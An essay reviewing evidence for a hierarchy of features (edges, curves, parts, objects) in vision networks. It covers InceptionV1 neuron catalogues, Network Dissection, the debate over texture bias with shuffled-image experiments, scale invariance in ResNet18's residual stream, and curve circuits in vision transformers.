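Chris Olah began the catalogue as a project to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron. The group gave some neurons far less attention than others, and it says it has low confidence in many of its categories, some of which it adopted only for convenience. An occasional mistake could change whether the strict version of the hierarchy appears to hold, but would hardly affect the evidence for the loose version.

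The labellers also knew which layer each neuron came from. Someone who expects edges in conv2d1 and parts of animals in mixed3b may label doubtful cases to match, and the catalogue would then fit the hierarchy partly because its makers expected it to. Hiding the layer would be hard, because the size of the pattern in an optimised image reveals it. A better check would be to show all 1,056 neurons the same drawn edges, lines and arcs, at sizes suited to their receptive fields, and to fix the thresholds for each label beforehand. This would test the part of the sequence from edges to curves without relying on anyone's judgement of a picture, though it would not help with heads or fur.

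Network Dissection labels neurons automatically by comparing their activations with outlined concepts, so a labeller's expectations don't influence the labels. In the networks that Bau and colleagues examined with it, colours and textures dominate the lower layers, and more detectors of objects and parts appear in the higher ones, which broadly agrees with the hierarchy. For early layers, though, the labels of individual neurons are often implausible. The OpenAI group found that the method labels many likely curve, boundary and eye detectors in mixed3b as weak matches for something else, often an object that such an early layer could hardly detect. For example, neuron 372 matches "cat" best, but it appears to respond to whiskers that point left.

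MIT CSAIL, the laboratory that developed the method, published two lists that contain a similar case. Both cover a first layer with 96 units. Ten units pass the usual threshold in one list and eight in the other. In each list, one of the passing units is labelled "sky", with an overlap score of 0.06 or 0.07. The rest have labels for colours and for a "veined" texture.

The units in these lists seem to be mixtures of neurons from the rotation experiment rather than the original neurons. But a mixture of first-layer neurons draws on the same small patch of the image as the neurons themselves, and that patch is too small to distinguish the sky from a blue wall. An automatic count based on the literal label would put an object in the first layer and falsely appear to refute the hierarchy. It also could not show which layer curves belong in, because curves are not on its list of concepts.

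### From parts to whole objects

Beyond mixed3b, the evidence for the hierarchy comes from selected circuits rather than a survey. The most elaborate is the dog-head circuit, which Olah and colleagues follow through four layers. InceptionV1 has two mirrored sets of neurons, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each set inhibits the other. A later layer combines them into neurons that respond to a head facing either way.

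The positions of the weights support this description. Neurons that detect a head together with a neck respond to the head only when it is on the correct side. The hierarchy predicts this kind of assembly from parts, but it could easily have been absent. Olah and colleagues point out that a much cruder neuron could also have worked, one that responds to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

Some neurons that detect parts of a head also influence the later head detectors directly, bypassing the left-facing and right-facing neurons, so the circuit is not a strict sequence either. The circuit proves that InceptionV1 assembles some objects from parts, but we can't tell from it how many, because Olah and colleagues chose it for being striking. ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog, so an elaborate dog detector was more useful for classifying its images than an elaborate detector of most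 other things.

### The case for texture

Even a perfect catalogue would only show which detectors a network has. In 2019, two papers cast doubt on whether networks trained on ImageNet classify by shape at all. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the outline of one object and the surface of another, such as an aeroplane covered in the texture of clocks. People mostly named the object that matched the outline, while convolutional networks mostly named the one that matched the texture. Brendel and Bethge reported that models using only local features approximate such networks surprisingly well.

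A local feature can be a curve, so the second result does not undermine claims about neurons that respond to patches of 91 pixels or less. It bears more on the later stages of the hierarchy, where the network supposedly arranges parts into a whole. The first result seems more damaging, because a network that classifies the outline of an aeroplane as a clock does not appear to rely much on outlines.

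Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to how these pictures were made and used. The texture-transfer method also transferred colours and pieces of contour, so the "texture" of a chair included recognisable bits of chair. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up far more area than the shape. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

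In their own experiment, they took 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories and made four altered versions of each, targeting one kind of information at a time. Two versions disrupted shape by cutting the photograph into a 3×3 or 6×6 grid and shuffling the pieces. The third reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and the fourth removed colour by converting the photograph to greyscale. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, and twelve networks classified the same pictures. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.

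| | Shuffled 3×3 | Shuffled 6×6 | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, not on texture. The comparison between the columns is not entirely fair, because the alterations differ in strength. By their measures, shuffling a 6×6 grid leaves only 18% of the shape information, while the smoothing filter leaves 52% of the texture. A network that relied on both equally could still perform worse after the shuffling. However, they report similar patterns with other alterations, including a blur that leaves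 only 35% of the texture.

The shuffled pictures, taken alone, are better evidence. By the same measures they keep all of their texture, yet the ResNet-50 with basic training loses almost three-quarters of its accuracy on them. If texture were enough for that network, it should have kept most of its accuracy. Shuffling also adds straight seams that no photograph contains, ten in a 6×6 grid and four in a 3×3 grid, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts may account for some of the loss. In a further test they suppressed two kinds of information at once. Accuracy was highest with only shape left, lower with only texture, and very low with only colour.

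The basic ResNet-50 loses most of its accuracy just as the pieces become too small for the arcs that the curve detectors of mixed3b prefer, which are roughly 60 pixels long with a radius of 60 pixels. The pictures are 224 pixels wide, so a 3×3 grid has pieces about 75 pixels across and a 6×6 grid has pieces about 37 pixels across. Such an arc can fit in one of the larger pieces but not in one of the smaller ones, even diagonally. This evidence is only suggestive, because the smaller pieces are also too small for many eyes, wheels and handles, and the experiment did not include InceptionV1.

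### Curve detectors in a network that follows texture

Suppose that Geirhos and colleagues were right about what these networks prefer. It still would not follow that the networks have no curve detectors, because a network can detect something and give it little weight. In an invented example, a network scores each category by

2 × (evidence from shape) + 3 × (evidence from texture),

where each kind of evidence is 0 or 1, and curve detectors supply part of the evidence from shape.

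| Picture | Score for "cat" | Score for "elephant" |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary cat | 5 | 0 |
| The outline of a cat with an elephant's skin | 2 | 3 |
| A cat without its texture | 2 | 0 |
| A cat with its shape scrambled | 3 | 0 |

This network labels the second picture "elephant", so the test with conflicting cues would classify it as biased towards texture. It also recognises the cat without any texture, so a test that suppresses texture would show that it doesn't need texture. Both results are correct, because the first test measures which cue determines the label when the two disagree, while the second measures whether the network can recognise the object without one of them. Its curve detectors work normally in both cases, and tests of single neurons would find them.

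Curve detectors might also contribute to the evidence from texture. Fur, woven cloth and the faces of many small clocks all contain curves, and InceptionV1 builds some of its fur detectors by combining simpler fur neurons in a converging arrangement. If the transferred textures included pieces of contour, as Burgert and colleagues argue, a network could have used its curve detectors to give the answer that counted as "texture".

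How much a network relies on each cue also depends on its training. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, but modern training raises accuracy on the 6×6 pictures from 28% to 62% of the original level. Burgert and colleagues also trained the basic version on satellite and medical images. The satellite networks depended more on texture, as one might expect with categories such as fields and residential areas, and the medical ones depended more on colour. A finding about reliance therefore applies to a network together with its training data, and can't be inferred from the detectors in its early layers.

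### Other convolutional networks and the visual cortex

Olah and colleagues report finding curve detectors in every non-trivial vision network they examined carefully. They show examples from InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also found some of the same low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, so these features do not depend on ImageNet's many photographs of dogs.

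They call this evidence anecdotal. Two neurons can be highly correlated without detecting the same thing. A detector of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies, for example, would respond to many of the same photographs. To show that two networks share a feature, one would have to test the neurons in both as thoroughly as neuron 379 was tested, and then check that similar weights connect them to similar earlier neurons. Even if all the examples are genuine, they support the claim that each network has some curve detectors, but not the claim that these detectors appear at the same point in each network.

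In 2018, Pospisil and colleagues compared curvature-tuned units in AlexNet with curvature-tuned neurons in V4, a middle stage of the monkey visual cortex. Unlike most such studies, Entezari and Bair (2019) started from a finding about the brain and used AlexNet to investigate it. Some neurons in the macaque cortex respond selectively to blur, and they wanted to know which features of natural scenes might explain this. They showed AlexNet simple shapes like those that other researchers had shown to monkeys, and then visualised what drove the units that preferred blur.

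Many of AlexNet's units in the early to middle stages were selective for blur. One prominent group responded to boundaries between a blurred region and a sharp one. These units seem very similar to the high-low frequency detectors of InceptionV1, and Entezari and Bair also suggest that they help to separate objects from their backgrounds. The two groups of researchers started from different questions and used different networks, so probably neither saw only what it was looking for. Their agreement is perhaps more persuasive here than on curves, because few people would have guessed beforehand that this feature existed.

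A similar hint exists for combing, the preference of curve detectors for short lines perpendicular to the curve. The OpenAI group mentions an experiment that applied a procedure much like feature visualisation to a neuron in V4 of a macaque. One of the images that excited the neuron most was a circular shape with lines sticking out of it. The group treats this as weak evidence, which seems right for a single neuron.

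None of these comparisons tests the order directly. Two systems could share curve detectors and blur detectors and still arrange them differently, and a cortical area does not correspond to a particular layer. A stronger result would be a feature that researchers first found in a network, then looked for and found in the brain. Olah and colleagues say that some neuroscientists have suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

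### When layers pass earlier features along

InceptionV1 sends all its information through each stage in turn, but most later networks have shortcuts. In a residual network such as ResNet18, a shortcut around each block of layers adds the block's input to its output. The sum is called the residual stream. A neuron after the addition can therefore combine a feature from an earlier depth with one the block has just computed.

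Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, found that some neurons detect one pattern at two sizes by adding a block's input to what the block computes. The input supplies the smaller version and the block's computation supplies the larger. He counted a neuron if enlarging the input's optimised image increased the block's response, and if the sum's responses to the small and large versions were within a factor of 1.5 of each other. In two of the blocks, about 18% of the neurons passed. One of them, neuron 215 in the sixth of the network's eight blocks, responds to what Longon describes as a complex curve.

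This is only slight evidence about curves, because Longon used optimised images and did not test the neuron with drawn arcs. He also fixed all the passing neurons in a block at their average activations. Relative to the loss on ordinary photographs, this lowered accuracy on enlarged photographs slightly more than fixing random neurons did. But his account of the addition matters for the hierarchy, because if one neuron receives signals for a small curve from before the block and for a large curve from within it, there is no single depth at which the network detects that curve.

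### Vision transformers

A vision transformer also has a residual stream, and it is a harder test of the hierarchy than any convolutional network. It cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and from the first layer each patch can take in information from every other patch, so no small receptive field forces its early features to be local or simple.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* covers CLIP, DINOv2 (which learned without labels) and a transformer trained to classify ImageNet images. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each of 11 layers per network and labelled 200 features from each layer, 6,600 in total. They assigned the features to categories such as colour, line, texture, shape and object, and checked one another's labels.

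In all three networks, colours and lines are prominent in the early layers, and objects and other meaningful categories become more common towards the end. The early features are local, although nothing in the architecture requires it. One feature in the first layer detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lies within a single patch. A feature several layers later responds to the foreheads of many different animals. Since the order appears without the constraint of receptive fields, and in a network trained without labels, it seems to be more than a by-product of how convolutional networks are built.

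For each layer, the researchers drew 640 random samples from a mixture of neurons and autoencoder features. The researchers and 16 people with no background in the field rated whether each sample was interpretable, without being told which kind it was. Both groups found the features easier to interpret than the neurons in every layer. Interpretability was lower in the middle layers than at either end. Some middle-layer features represent things such as the gap between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene, which have no obvious place in a sequence from edges to objects.

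The blind rating covered how interpretable a feature was, not its category, so the labellers' expectations may still have influenced the progression. A representative sample of 200 can estimate a common category's share to within about seven percentage points, but it can miss a rare category. The category "line" includes both curved and straight lines, so its share can't show whether straight lines come first.

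In a separate test, the study found curve detectors in the second layer of the transformer trained on ImageNet. Each has its own preferred angle, and together they cover the full circle. The study then traced which earlier features contribute to a detector of the upper half of a curve, using gradients to estimate how much each feature affects the next. Counting layers from 0, colour contrasts in layer 0 contribute to a line detector in layer 1, which contributes to a curve detector in layer 2. Lines and curves together produce the more complex detector in layer 3.

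This closely resembles the route from edges and lines to curves in InceptionV1. The evidence is a traced example rather than a count, but the two kinds of network have so little else in common that they could easily have differed here too. CLIP and DINOv2 also combine lines at different angles into curves.

Traces from single photographs are less orderly. For a green apple, the most important features are green colour up to layer 5, a round shape from layer 6, round fruit in layer 8 and the variety Granny Smith in layer 9, much as expected from the hierarchy. For a street sign, the letters appear as stripes in layer 0, diagonal lines in layer 1 and curves in layer 2. The network starts to recognise them as letters and digits in layer 3, well before a round shape matters for the apple. For a tabby cat, a feature for whiskers appears as early as layer 2, alongside the curves. As with neuron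 372 of InceptionV1, it is hard to say whether such a feature detects part of a cat or only thin lines at a certain angle.

The hierarchy of edges, shapes and parts also leaves out features that the network uses to locate things. Some features in the early layers respond to a particular row, column or patch of the image, regardless of what appears there. Later layers combine them with other features to detect, for example, the left side of an object.

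The residual stream also makes the proportions by layer harder to interpret. Each layer adds to what it receives instead of replacing it, so a line feature in layer 5 may be one from layer 1 that is still present. When the researchers traced the apple, they found that each circuit feature's most similar feature in the next layer was also in the circuit. A count of all the features in a layer therefore combines new and inherited features, which probably makes the change between layers look more gradual than it is. To test the order in such a network, researchers would need to count separately the features that each layer computes for the first time.
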